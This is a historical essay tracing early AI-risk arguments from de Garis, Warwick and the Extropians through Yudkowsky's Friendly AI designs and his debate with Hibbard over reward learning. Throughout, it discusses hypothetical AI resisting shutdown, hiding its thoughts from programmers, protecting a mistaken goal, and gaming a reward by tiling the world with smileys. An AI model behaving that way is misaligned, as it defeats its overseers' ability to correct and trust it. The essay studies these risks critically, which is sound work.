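He carried on because he thought the danger was a long way off. He told Goertzel that "real AI" was still "many decades away", since nobody knew how the brain stores a memory or what an idea is. Researchers would first have to scan a brain in detail, which he expected to become possible in a decade or two. Until then, robots would clean houses and teach children. He did not expect to live to see a true artilect. An article in the Melbourne paper The Age, which Colvin (2000) forwarded as *Robokitty and Artificial brain building*,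 gave readers a different impression. It predicted that de Garis's next brain would reach the level of a "village idiot" by about 2007, and that a third, vastly larger than a human's, would follow in about 2011. Those levels were based on neuron counts, and de Garis himself said that size was necessary for intelligence but not enough.

He repeated the argument for years. In 2008, while directing a "China-Brain Project" at Xiamen University, he again predicted in a conference paper, which had the same title as the book, that the question would dominate world politics later in the century.

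### Opacity or power

De Garis knew from his own work that evolved circuits are hard to understand. In the 1996 paper he wrote that as long as the scores keep rising, the internal complexity of an evolving system "is irrelevant". For him the method's great attraction was that engineers could build things too complicated for them to design. He admitted that it might not be good science, since the products "tend to be black boxes", but he did not add that this might also make them less safe.

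The impossibility of understanding the machine is central to the 1990 essay. De Garis wrote that humans could never be sure of an artilect's attitudes because of its "unfathomable complexity". But he thought people would fail to understand it because it was more intelligent than they were, and that following a change in its brain "requires a greater intellect than we possess". His problem in Kyoto was different, because there nobody could easily explain a module of 1,000 neurons that was not intelligent at all.

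De Garis's discussion of self-modification is the part of the essay closest to later safety arguments. He expected artilects to carry out "Darwinian experiments" on themselves, making random changes and keeping the ones that worked. Their "moral circuits" might then change too, whatever code of conduct their makers had initially given them. Yudkowsky and others argued in the 2000s that evolved programs cannot keep a goal fixed, but de Garis's argument covered any machine clever enough to redesign itself, however people had built the first version. He reasoned that every mind has some top-level structures that no higher structure evaluates. A machine that altered those would have no standard for telling whether the change was an improvement, except perhaps survival.

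An obvious reply is that the machine could judge a proposed change by its current goals and refuse any change that would replace them. Yudkowsky's plan for a Friendly AI depended on something like this. De Garis did not consider this reply. He thought it naive to expect docile artilects, and said that a machine that simply obeyed would not be an artilect in his sense.

By 2001 he was writing more about power. The Terrans' main argument was still that artilects would be too complex to predict, but he illustrated it with people swatting mosquitoes and a human trying to talk to a rock. The only remedy he gave the Terrans was never to build artilects. If he had feared evolved circuits because they were opaque, a more transparent design would have been a natural solution to consider, and he had been lying awake looking for a solution. He had no special complaint against neural networks, and seems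 to have believed that anything so much more intelligent than people would be unpredictable and dangerous, whatever it was made of.

### Kevin Warwick

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was another robot-builder who warned the public. The day after his book *March of the Machines* came out in March 1997, Warwick (1997) argued in a newspaper article, *Come in humans, your time is up*, that humans dominate the earth only because they are the most intelligent things on it, and that machines would soon be more intelligent. He predicted slavery and "human farms", and said switching the machines off would not help, because a country that switched off its automatic defences would be helpless and nobody could switch off the internet.

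His robots were small wheeled vehicles. *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots* (Warwick, Kelly and colleagues, 1995) describes them as carrying their own power and computing. Salon (1999) reported that they taught themselves to move around a pen without hitting the walls, and that one of them had trained another. Neither these descriptions nor Warwick's article mentions neural networks. He based his case on the advantages of machines in general, such as intelligence spread over a network, and on military competition. Like de Garis, he expected self-modification to favour survival. He argued in the book that machines which changed themselves towards a will to survive would be more likely to resist being turned off. He was less careful than de Garis about dates, and the publisher's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years.

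### The Extropians

The Extropians were enthusiasts for life extension, space travel and superhuman intelligence, and Yudkowsky was already posting to their mailing list in the late 1990s. Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer who had written a book about the coming technological explosion, kept track of de Garis there. In December 1997 he recalled that the plan to build a brain in Japan had caused a "flurry" on the list about a year earlier. He had checked the website to see whether de Garis was on schedule, and posted what he found without comment. His message included the billion neurons and the household cleaning robots but not the war. The article Terry Colvin forwarded in May 2000 did include the warning, under a line about the extermination of the human race, but Colvin added no opinion of his own.

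Of the three, only Broderick's post of August 2002 contains much of a verdict. "Is he a dud?" he asked, and answered that de Garis was now an associate professor in Utah. He called the story of the unpaid machine a "grumpy tale", and introduced the news that de Garis had moved on to quantum computing with the words "That damned receding Spike". The Spike was his name for the moment when technology would escape human control, and he wanted it to come sooner.

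The two people who wrote these three messages treated de Garis as a sign of how soon superhuman machines would arrive, and neither discussed in them whether he was right to be afraid. This is too little evidence to show what the whole list thought. Outside the list, Goertzel did address the warning. He thought the dilemma was real but doubted the forecast, and expected any future world war to be about religion, money and national pride. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom de Garis had asked to write a book on the ethics of artilects, replied that he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

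## 1996 to 2003: Yudkowsky's plan for an AI programmed by hand

In September 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier suggested to the Extropians' mailing list that AI researchers could copy the brain's neural network. Artificial networks did some tasks well despite being very simple, so he found it easy to predict that memory, analogy, imagination and intuition would emerge in better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about nineteen, replied on 14 September in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He described classical AI, his name for symbolic AI, as the idea that symbols are the basic units of computation, and connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that it "has to be caught in a neural net". He called both "flat wrong". He wrote that neither approach would make thought appear by magic, and that somebody would have to program it "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD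 WORK".

Yudkowsky claimed that neural networks alone would not produce general intelligence, but he gave little support for this because he thought people had debated the question often enough already. He also dismissed a bad argument for networks, that many more abilities would emerge because a few already had. His objections were not about danger. His definition of connectionism left out a middle position, in which people design a network's structure and training sets its weights. Engineers built neural networks that way in 1998 and still do.

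### Coding a Transhuman AI

A week earlier he had put his own design on the web. In *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the document as about half complete at 210 kilobytes. One of its joke titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where a "Power" is a superhuman mind. He said that Max More, a leading Extropian, had provoked him into writing it by doubting that human-level AI would lead to anything beyond the human level.

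Yudkowsky's design was for a seed AI, a term he claimed in *Re: seed AI* (1999) to have invented. His correspondent, Rob Harris, asked how he would make a program "understand" its own code. In much of his writing from these years, Yudkowsky tried to answer that question.

In the 1998 message, Yudkowsky described an AI with two levels. The low level consists of ordinary algorithms, which are very fast and "downright stupid" and cannot cope with inconsistent or incomplete information. The high level is conscious, can cope with such information, and directs the algorithms. It would use symbolic AI only for things like arithmetic and chess, much as Charpentier might use a pocket calculator. Charpentier had praised natural networks for holding conflicting beliefs, and Yudkowsky replied that his high level would have all the "magical capabilities" Charpentier saw in neural nets without being a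 neural net.

Charpentier also asked how anyone could program analogy. Yudkowsky pointed him to Copycat, a program by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his student Melanie Mitchell that solves puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Copycat looks for bonds, such as the one between a letter and its successor in the alphabet. It gathers bonded letters into groups and describes the letter that changed, in this case as the last in its group. That leads to *ijl*, the answer most people give. Yudkowsky drew a general method from this, which was to program an ability by breaking it down into the basic elements of perception beneath it and programming those. But Copycat's makers had chosen a tiny world with few elements, so their success is weak evidence that people can break down every ability a mind needs.

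Vision was his more ambitious example. *Coding a Transhuman AI* praised the neuroscientist David Marr for working out the steps between a flat image and a model of solid objects. Yudkowsky described those steps as an ordered series in which a lot of code extracts higher and higher features, with nothing chaotic or random about it. In 1999 he answered a question about this on the list, writing in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that AI needed the same thing for code. By May 2000 he called this sense for programs a "codic cortex", and in *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) he insisted that he meant the comparison with the visual cortex to be exact. The codic cortex would notice a program's low-level features, then higher ones, as the visual cortex does with a scene. Vision turned out to be an unlucky choice of example, because the Toronto network beat hand-designed vision systems in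 2012.

Another correspondent objected that a program optimising its own ability to optimise programs sounded circular and empty. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Seed AI*, answered that several modules would share the optimising, including modules for causal analysis, for combining parts into designs and for rules of thumb, as well as a specialised one for code. In an earlier message in the thread, he had written that each module would show obvious signs of falling short, and that the same modules would serve other abilities too. His answer works only if the AI can tell its modules apart and identify what each is for.

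Yudkowsky was confident in those years. Announcing version 2.0a in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In a later note in *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy document, he added that a better understanding of seed AI might let people build one with fewer resources than he had thought.

By April 2001 Yudkowsky described intelligence as a stack in which code supports sensory modalities (senses such as vision), modalities support concepts, and structures of concepts make up thoughts. In his example, the words "green hotdog" call up the concept of a hotdog, "green" modifies it, and the result is a picture in the visual cortex. He thought symbolic AI had only the structure, with empty tokens where the concepts should be. When Jim Fehlinger asked which side the design was on, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Contextualizing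 seed-AI proposals* that the answer to "symbolic or connectionist" was a resounding "No".

About an hour later he replied to Damien Broderick, who had sent him lecture notes on networks that recall a whole pattern from a fragment. Yudkowsky wrote that Hopfield networks, the best-known type, were fine for "a monolayer problem" but lacked the structure needed to visualise a triangular lightbulb. This was a fair technical objection to that kind of network, though networks with many layers can now draw triangular lightbulbs.

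### Mistaking one mechanism for a mind

Yudkowsky (2002) gave the argument missing from the 1998 message in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper he circulated as a draft in April 2002 and published in 2007. He wrote that human intelligence is not the result of one simple principle, because the cortex has 52 distinct areas in each hemisphere and the mind consists of many subsystems that depend on one another. He compared these subsystems to the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen rather than helping anyone run down prey, but without which a human would die and not merely run more slowly.

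Yudkowsky blamed AI's poor record on "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes for finding a simple layer beneath complicated phenomena, and he thought AI researchers had hoped to do the same for the mind. They picked a single feature of human thought, such as logic, parallelism or fuzziness, and announced that the rest would follow from it. When it did not, they dropped the idea and tried another. He cited EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. He thought its results were significant, if perhaps mildly exaggerated, but hardly anyone had reused its methods. Even Lenat apparently did not use them in his next project, CYC, a knowledge base typed in by hand.

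Yudkowsky gave neural networks as another example. Enthusiasts had advertised them as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He replied that enthusiasts could at most have claimed the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong. But he also wrote that neural networks and evolutionary programs are "generically intelligent", though not generally intelligent. People can train them on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", meaning a problem where small changes lead steadily enough towards a good answer. This implies that networks can solve more problems as computers get faster, but Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion. He expected such methods to support the early stages of a larger system, but did not think they could replace it.

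Even if Yudkowsky was right that a mind needs many specialised parts, it doesn't follow that people have to write them. Evolution, which he called an unintelligent process, produced the brain by variation and selection, and a short training rule might likewise produce a complicated network. His case for hand programming also needed the premise that human foresight would reach the goal sooner than a blind search on the computers available. He argued that designers can plan ahead and change several parts at once, and that an AI with even a little general intelligence can help build the rest of itself. So the disagreement over hand programming is partly about how much computing a search needs and how hard the design is. Bostrom had taken the opposite view in 1998, favouring a few learning rules.

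Yudkowsky recognized that past failure can be a weak argument. He noted that researchers had failed to build intelligence without senses, but had also failed to build intelligence that does not walk on two legs. The same caution applies to his own history of AI's failures, most of which happened on computers whose power Moravec rated no higher than an insect's.

### Creating Friendly AI

Before that paper, Yudkowsky had written at near-book length about making such a machine benevolent, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He thought the most likely scenario was a single seed AI that improved itself extremely fast and gained nearly absolute physical power. He therefore borrowed a rule from bridge builders, who plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted designers to assume that only weeks or hours would separate the first takeoff from superintelligence,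 that they would have no chance to shut the AI down, and that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. He also wanted the AI's friendliness to survive programming mistakes, radiation flipping bits in memory, and a move to rewirable chips of the kind de Garis used.

In Yudkowsky's plan, programmers would hand-code an architecture that gave the AI the goal of learning what Friendliness is, rather than a list of moral rules. The AI would then learn much of the content of Friendliness from the programmers' answers and their reasons for them. He thought arguments about particular rules were "the icing on the cake", and that with a good enough architecture, even a teacher going on gut instinct might succeed.

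The architecture distinguishes supergoals, which the AI values for themselves, from subgoals, which it values only because it predicts that they lead to a supergoal. Friendliness is the only supergoal. If taking action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has 8.94, A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A inherits a value of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29, and loses it if the AI learns that the event does not lead to A. Yudkowsky called a goal system of this kind "clean". Self-improvement is also a subgoal, which the AI pursues because a better AI will do more good. He called it a "hack" for a programmer to make self-improvement a supergoal in order to speed things up.

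In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI learns which subgoals are worthwhile partly by treating its programmers' statements as evidence. In his example, the AI gives a 10% chance to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries, so the idea is true in 10,000 of the 100,000 possible worlds it imagines.

- In 9,000 of those 10,000, the programmer says that curiosity leads to discoveries.
- In the other 90,000, where the idea is false, the programmer says so by mistake in only 9.

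When the AI hears the statement, it must be in one of these 9,009 worlds, and the idea is true in 9,000 of them, so the probability rises from 10% to 99.9%. Nearly all of this rise comes from assuming that programmers hardly ever make such a statement when the idea is false. If they did so in 1% of the false worlds, the probability would be 91%, and if they did so in 10%, it would be 50%. The programmers also supply the AI's initial belief about how reliable they are, which Yudkowsky admitted was "an unfortunate circularity". He thought it tolerable because the AI can test that belief. If the AI finds that its programmers are right only 80% of the time when they claim 99% certainty, it will start reading their "99%" as 80%, so he insisted that they never exaggerate.

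The AI also learns from its own failures. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI alone at night has a camera, a microphone and a monitor, and wants to hear a loud noise. After watching a thunderstorm, it gives an 80% probability to the theory that flashes cause noise, so it flashes its monitor. If the theory is true, noise should follow 95% of the time. The AI hears nothing, and the theory's probability falls to about 17%. After a second failure, the probability falls to about 1%, and the AI stops trying. Yudkowsky wrote that desirability should "backpropagate" through the AI's predictions, but this differs from backpropagation in a neural network, because a failure lowers the probability of one hypothesis that a programmer could read, instead of slightly changing a great many weights.

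The third part of the plan deals with the AI rewriting itself. Programmers cannot force anything on an AI that can change every byte of its own memory. Any feature they add must appear in the AI's picture of itself, with a justification the AI accepts, or the AI will eventually delete it as dead code. Yudkowsky's example was a sorting algorithm. If someone replaces it with a slower one, and even erases the AI's memory of the original, an AI that wants to be efficient will sooner or later work out the fast one again. He wanted Friendliness to be just as resilient. An AI offered unfriendly goals would foresee unfriendly results and refuse. De Garis had not considered this reply when he worried about artilects altering their own values.

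But a sorting algorithm can be tested externally by its speed, and an AI has no comparable test of whether its idea of Friendliness is wrong. An AI with a slightly mistaken supergoal would protect the mistake. Yudkowsky saw this, and listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the tendencies to avoid. The Alignment Forum's summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, calls his remedy external reference semantics. The AI would treat its current supergoals as a correctable attempt to describe something outside itself, rather than as correct by definition. In June 2002 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he had been after a strategy that would "*always* work", whatever he could imagine throwing at it. He sketched a conversation in which a programmer and the AI discuss several cases of designers horrified to find that they had built the goal system all wrong. The hard part is making sure the AI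 looks for the right thing outside itself. Yudkowsky said that one way to phrase the whole challenge was to write a reference so unambiguous that an AI could learn all of Friendliness from it without supervision.

### Trained and evolved systems

Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that its theory of intelligence was neither "classical AI" nor "neural networks". He said little about the safety of neural networks, and most of it is in a table of assumptions. He listed "human-observable cognition", which would let people know for certain that the AI is Friendly, among the assumptions that careful designers should not rely on. They should instead assume that an AI trying to hide unfriendly thoughts would probably succeed.

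The same column includes "self-opaque neural nets", by which Yudkowsky had in mind an AI whose training persists, whose mind has some inertia, and which lacks the skill to rewrite its goals or resist its programmers' changes. He treated a network's opacity to itself as making the AI easier to control, but warned designers not to count on that opacity. This is almost the reverse of his 2006 objection that networks are unsafe because their makers cannot see inside them.

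He was more negative about evolving AIs. Some people had proposed breeding whole societies of them, and Yudkowsky thought this would make Friendliness "substantially more difficult", whether or not it was the most efficient way to develop AI. A few years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) used directed evolution as one of its examples of how to wipe out the human species.

He also conceded that brains had an advantage. A person about to drop a refrigerator from a third-floor window notices at once that this could kill someone, because the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses recognise patterns easily. An AI running on 32 fast processors might be many times worse at spotting which of its actions are dangerous, however good its intentions. He thought self-improving rules of thumb like EURISKO's could probably make up for this, "but I could be wrong". Neural networks later became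 very good at this kind of recognition.

### Which parts need a transparent system

| Part of the plan | What must be legible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rewrites its own code | the code, and what each part is for | the AI |
| Features survive the rewriting | the feature and the reason for it | the AI |
| Subgoals take their value from one supergoal | goals, separate from predictions | the AI, and the programmers who write the supergoal |
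| Programmers' statements count as evidence | nothing inside the AI | nobody |
| The AI checks its plans for disasters | the predicted results of each plan | the AI |
| Programmers confirm that the goals are still Friendly | the AI's goals and thoughts | the programmers |

Most rows require the AI to understand itself. A neural network with access to its own weights can copy or change them, but it would not learn from them what they are for. Even so, a network might learn from its teachers' statements and predict the consequences of a plan without anyone being able to see how it does either.

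The last row requires the AI's mind to be transparent to people. Yudkowsky had told designers not to assume this, though he wanted it as an extra. Programmers would point out cases of "obscuration", meaning anything that interfered with their view of the AI's mind, and the AI would learn to avoid it. This relies on the AI's cooperation, so it would be least reliable with an AI that had already become hostile, which would have reason to obscure its mind just when the programmers most needed to see it.

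Yudkowsky argued for a legible goal system. He thought people tend to rationalise messy designs, and that for Friendliness they should be strongly prejudiced in favour of clean ones. If a system came to value things merely because they were associated with things it already valued, it would learn to value a flash that came before a noise it wanted, and would keep flashing its monitor whether or not the noise followed. In humans, he wrote, nobody can point to the level where the supergoals are, and he called the human goal system a "godawful mess". This is a good reason to be wary of copying the brain's motives, and it is also relevant to trained networks, whose goals may not be stored in any one place.

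Yudkowsky mostly took it for granted that the rest of the mind would be legible. Legibility followed from the definition of a seed AI, which has to understand its own code. He had chosen a seed AI because he thought it was the way to get superintelligence, before he was asking how to make a superintelligence safe. He did not show that a hand-written mind would stay legible as it grew, and some of his own views suggest that it might not. He wrote that people cannot program thoughts in the way they program code. His "Law of Pragmatism" held that any form of thinking mathematicians can formalise is too simple to contribute much to intelligence. Minsky's 1990 warning about large sets of hand-written rules is another reason for doubt. The Singularity Institute's later researchers hoped to describe an ideal reasoner mathematically, so they had to abandon the Law of Pragmatism, but they kept the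 assumption that somebody would understand the machine.

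## 2001 to 2011: the argument that neural networks are too opaque to be safe

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that a neural network's inability to inspect its own workings might make an AI easier to control, though he told designers not to count on it. By 2006 he saw the opacity of neural networks as a reason not to build a powerful AI out of them. He makes this argument most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008).

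Only a few sentences of the chapter deal directly with neural networks, and they lean on arguments from other parts of it. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that rewrites itself must keep its goal exactly, through every rewrite.
2. Neural networks are opaque, and nobody can easily make them transparent.
3. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs much as de Garis bred his circuits, preserves a goal only approximately.
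4. Nobody can add safety to a finished AI at the end.
5. The most powerful existing methods are therefore the wrong foundation for a Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about safety. He granted that neural networks and evolutionary programming had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades", and he did not argue in this passage that their power would stop growing.

### Keeping a goal through every rewrite

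People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could edit out any constraint. He answered, much as he had in 2001, that an AI able to change its goal need not want to. He said he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

An AI that wants to keep its goal might still damage it by accident while rewriting itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues considered an AI that makes a million changes to its own code and must avoid a catastrophic error in every one. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Raising that to 99% would mean cutting the risk per change to one in a hundred million, which is too low for ordinary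 testing to establish.

Yudkowsky's model was the way engineers check computer chips. A chip with 155 million transistors is too complicated for people to check by eye, and a company can't repair it after selling it. So an engineer suggests the intermediate steps of a proof that the design is correct, one program fills in the details, and a much simpler program checks every step. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might combine the engineer's inventiveness with the checker's reliability to prove each change to itself safe before making it. He did not work this out, but pointed to a related idea by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose "Gödel machine" rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

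Engineers can prove that a circuit multiplies correctly because they can write down what multiplication is. Similarly, to prove that a new version of an AI has the same goal as the old one, someone, or the AI itself, must be able to write down the goal. In the goal system Yudkowsky designed in 2001, the goal was an explicit item that a program could copy and compare. A neural network may have no such item, only millions of weights that together make it behave as if it had a goal.

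### Opaque networks

Yudkowsky also had a more general reason for wanting to understand the machine. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can work out what every possible program does. Engineers can still build chips that multiply, because they choose designs they understand. The theorem is about all programs at once, so it does not show that any particular neural network is unpredictable. But it makes the way people choose a program important, and training chooses weights that reduce the error, whether or not anybody can understand them.

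Yudkowsky used chess to explain why understanding a machine's goal matters more as the machine gets better. He could not predict a stronger player's moves, or he would be at least as strong himself, but he could predict that the player would win because he knew what the player was trying to do. People will be unable to check a superhuman AI's plans move by move, and will have to rely on knowing its goal. With a neural network, he wrote, "the user has no idea how the neural net is making its decisions".

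He was comparing neural networks with an ideal, because nobody had hand-written a general AI whose decisions people could follow. He even wrote in 2008 that a neural network is easier to analyse than a logic program whose knowledge people have typed in. His statement that networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque" was also a judgement about the tools of 2006, and researchers have since learned to trace some of what happens inside networks.

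Also, the complaint about opacity is that people can't understand neural networks, whereas keeping a goal through a million rewrites requires the AI to understand itself. An AI that learned to read its own weights could keep its goal without its makers ever finding out whether it was the goal they wanted.

### Evolved programs

Yudkowsky objected that evolutionary programming gives people code that does what they ask, most of the time, in the circumstances they tested, but that "may also do something else on the side". Suppose someone breeds programs to sort lists of numbers and scores each one on a thousand lists. If no test list repeats a number, a program that sorts perfectly but also deletes duplicates will get full marks. The scoring rule is right, but it only constrains the program on the lists the breeder tested.

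De Garis had not minded what went on inside an evolving system as long as its scores kept rising, which is sensible if the scores measure everything that matters. But a self-improving AI would repeat the process many times, and anything the scores didn't measure in one generation could influence the design of the next. Yudkowsky therefore called evolutionary programming "intrinsically unsuited" to Friendly AI, a stronger criticism than he made of neural networks.

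His criticism of evolved programs also applies to trained networks. Backpropagation, too, adjusts a program until it does well on examples, without guaranteeing that it will do well on other cases. The chapter discusses that problem in neural networks separately, using the story of the Army and its tanks.

### Why safety could not wait

Yudkowsky wrote that "Friendly AI is not a module" that someone can invent when it is needed and add to a finished design. He compared the situation to the Y2K problem, in which programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, and companies later paid heavily to fix the software before 2000. His "nightmare scenario" was a world full of mature, powerful, publicly available AI techniques that combine to produce an unfriendly AI, but that nobody can use to build a friendly one without redoing three decades of work.

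Yudkowsky also worried that neural networks might succeed as parts of something larger. He thought that faster computers reduced the understanding people needed to build an AI. His extreme case was natural selection, which had produced human intelligence with enormous computation and no understanding. But he thought faster computers did nothing to make an AI friendly, and he joked that every eighteen months the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* similarly lists, as one path to general intelligence, imitating the brain by using neural nets or evolutionary algorithms to build dozens of components and then joining them together.

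But he had a low opinion of the people who had expected backpropagation to produce intelligence. He compared them to alchemists, who also could not explain why their recipe should work. He feared that later researchers would accumulate working algorithms until the combination was intelligent, and would believe, with as little reason, that it was friendly. The comparison is fair about the reasoning, but unlike the people he criticized, the alchemists were also wrong about the result.

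### The network that learned the weather

In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers had 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each kind until it classified them all correctly, and it then classified the other 100 correctly too. The Pentagon soon handed it back because it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers' tank pictures came from cloudy days and those of empty forest from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

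The researchers in the story were careful to hold back half of the photographs, which guards against a network that has merely memorised its examples. A network that guessed would classify all 100 new photographs correctly only about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so the test showed that the network had learned a real difference between the two groups. It could not show which difference, because in both halves the weather also differed between the photographs with tanks and those without.

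The story looks like a legend, possibly based on a real experiment whose details have been lost. Yudkowsky called it possibly apocryphal in a footnote and said he had found only unreferenced versions, such as one in a 2000 tutorial on backpropagation. He kept the footnote when part of the chapter was republished as Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Colin Allen, who wrote a critical reply for the same volume, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier, so people were telling it by about 1987. Yudkowsky's version names no researcher, laboratory or year, and the details change between tellings. In the version in Mind Matters (2020), the system learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the pictures.

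People still tell the story because similar failures do occur. Dermatologists have found, for example, that surgeons' ink marks can push a network towards a diagnosis of melanoma. But the photographs caused the mistake in the story, and any learning program trained on the same 200 could have made it. The network's opacity made the mistake hard to find. If the program had learned a short list of explicit rules, somebody could have read them and noticed that the first was about the brightness of the sky.

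### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard proposed in "Super-intelligent machines", a 2001 article, that people should give intelligent machines emotions instead of laws. He thought that rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics were hopelessly ambiguous, and that it was better to design a machine whose motives led it to behave safely. In the passage that Yudkowsky later chose to quote, the plan has three parts:

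1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their innate values. The machines get positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.
3. The complex machines learn to predict the future, as investors' programs try to predict share prices, and so to act in ways that will make people happy later on.

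Hibbard called the resulting emotion unconditional love for all humans. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a machine rewarded for happy faces, voices and body language could get them by giving people a euphoria drug, or by building "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The reward would seem to work while the machine was too weak to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight. In the same discussion, Goertzel suggested that the real division was between people who expected one AI to improve itself very suddenly and people who expected gradual progress. If progress is gradual, somebody may see the first mannequins and change the reward. Yudkowsky assumed that by the time the machine could make mannequins,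 nobody would be able to change it.

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces. He imagined engineers training a network to tell smiling people from frowning ones, and asked whether it would put a tiny drawing of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If so, and if a superintelligence had this network as its values, would "the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces"? While the machine is young, it can produce what the network recognises only by making people smile, as its makers intend, but later it has other ways. Yudkowsky classed this as a technical failure, in which the code does not do what its makers think it does, rather than a philosophical failure, in which the code works but the makers wanted the wrong thing.

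### Hibbard's replies

Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists for comments on the draft in June 2006, and Hibbard was annoyed to find himself in it. Hibbard (2006), *Reply to AIRisk*, summarises his four objections.

Reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, and is distinct from neural networks. Like Yudkowsky's own writing, it separates a machine's motives from the means of achieving them. Many algorithms might solve the problem, including ones that nobody has discovered. Hibbard counted evolution as reinforcement learning, since survival rewards useful mutations, and also scientific method, since successful predictions reward theories. He thought that the brain learned this way too, by very complex and unknown algorithms. He had never claimed that networks like the Army's were adequate for intelligence, and he thought that networks without feedback certainly were not.

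Hibbard argued that the smiley scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley from a face. He wrote that even simple networks could learn that distinction, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

Hibbard had already given up the idea criticised in this scenario. In a 2004 paper he replaced the hard-wired recogniser with two sets of learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward would be the agreement of the people it already recognised. The other would learn how to behave, with human happiness as its reward.

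Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had not said what he was claiming. If reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, there was no danger to discuss, and if it could, Yudkowsky should show that it must lead to unfriendly machines in general. Hibbard then offered a stronger version of the proposal for Yudkowsky to attack. In it, the machine recognises human emotion as accurately as any person. It gives death the worst possible value, so it has no motive to kill unhappy people, and it averages happiness, so it gains nothing by increasing the population. It also gives more weight to reducing unhappiness than to increasing happiness.

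Yudkowsky called this last list "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

### Telling things apart and sorting them as people want

Yudkowsky explained that he had singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted quotations from named people, and Hibbard had published his idea in a journal instead of an email. He added a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply. Yudkowsky wrote that the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from labelled examples, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake. He argued that the mistake was foolish only in comparison with what the programmers intended.

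A smarter machine would not notice the error and correct it either. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so there is no separate AI to review the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing.

His second reply, which Hibbard quoted nearly in full on 15 June, has the best version of the argument. A superintelligence could of course tell a smiley from a smiling person. So could an ordinary network, and a program could do it simply by checking whether the two images were identical. The question was which class the machine would put each of them in. Yudkowsky gave an example with two lists of objects. The machine trains on the first list and meets the second after it has become a superintelligence. Two different rules fit everything in the first list:

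| Objects | Rule 1: a person smiling | Rule 2: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 smiles | yes | yes |
| Training: 12 dogs, cats, boats and a car | no | no |
| Later: 2 smiles | yes | yes |
| Later: 3 smileys | no | yes |
| Later: 13 dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and tiny factories | no | no |

Nothing in the smileys themselves makes the first rule correct. The training list does not contain the information that it is correct, so the machine needs to get that information from another source.

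Many different rules can fit the same labelled examples. A picture of three by three pixels, each black or white, can take 512 forms, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort those forms into two classes. Labelling 100 of the forms still leaves 2⁴¹² ways that fit every label. The learning method determines which one the machine uses, and if the machine's makers do not know how, they may find out only when it receives a new input.

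This distinction later became familiar as the difference between knowing and caring. A superintelligence in Hibbard's scenario might know that people don't count a smiley as a happy person, and even that its makers had meant to reward something else. That knowledge would make its predictions about people more accurate, but would change what it pursued only if it already had the goal of doing what its makers meant.

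The scenario is therefore consistent, contrary to Hibbard's charge of contradiction. But his reading was somewhat understandable. The question in the chapter is whether a *network* would mistake one picture for another, which sounds like an error of perception, and perception improves with intelligence. The explanation that the mistake would be in the machine's values appears mostly in the emails.

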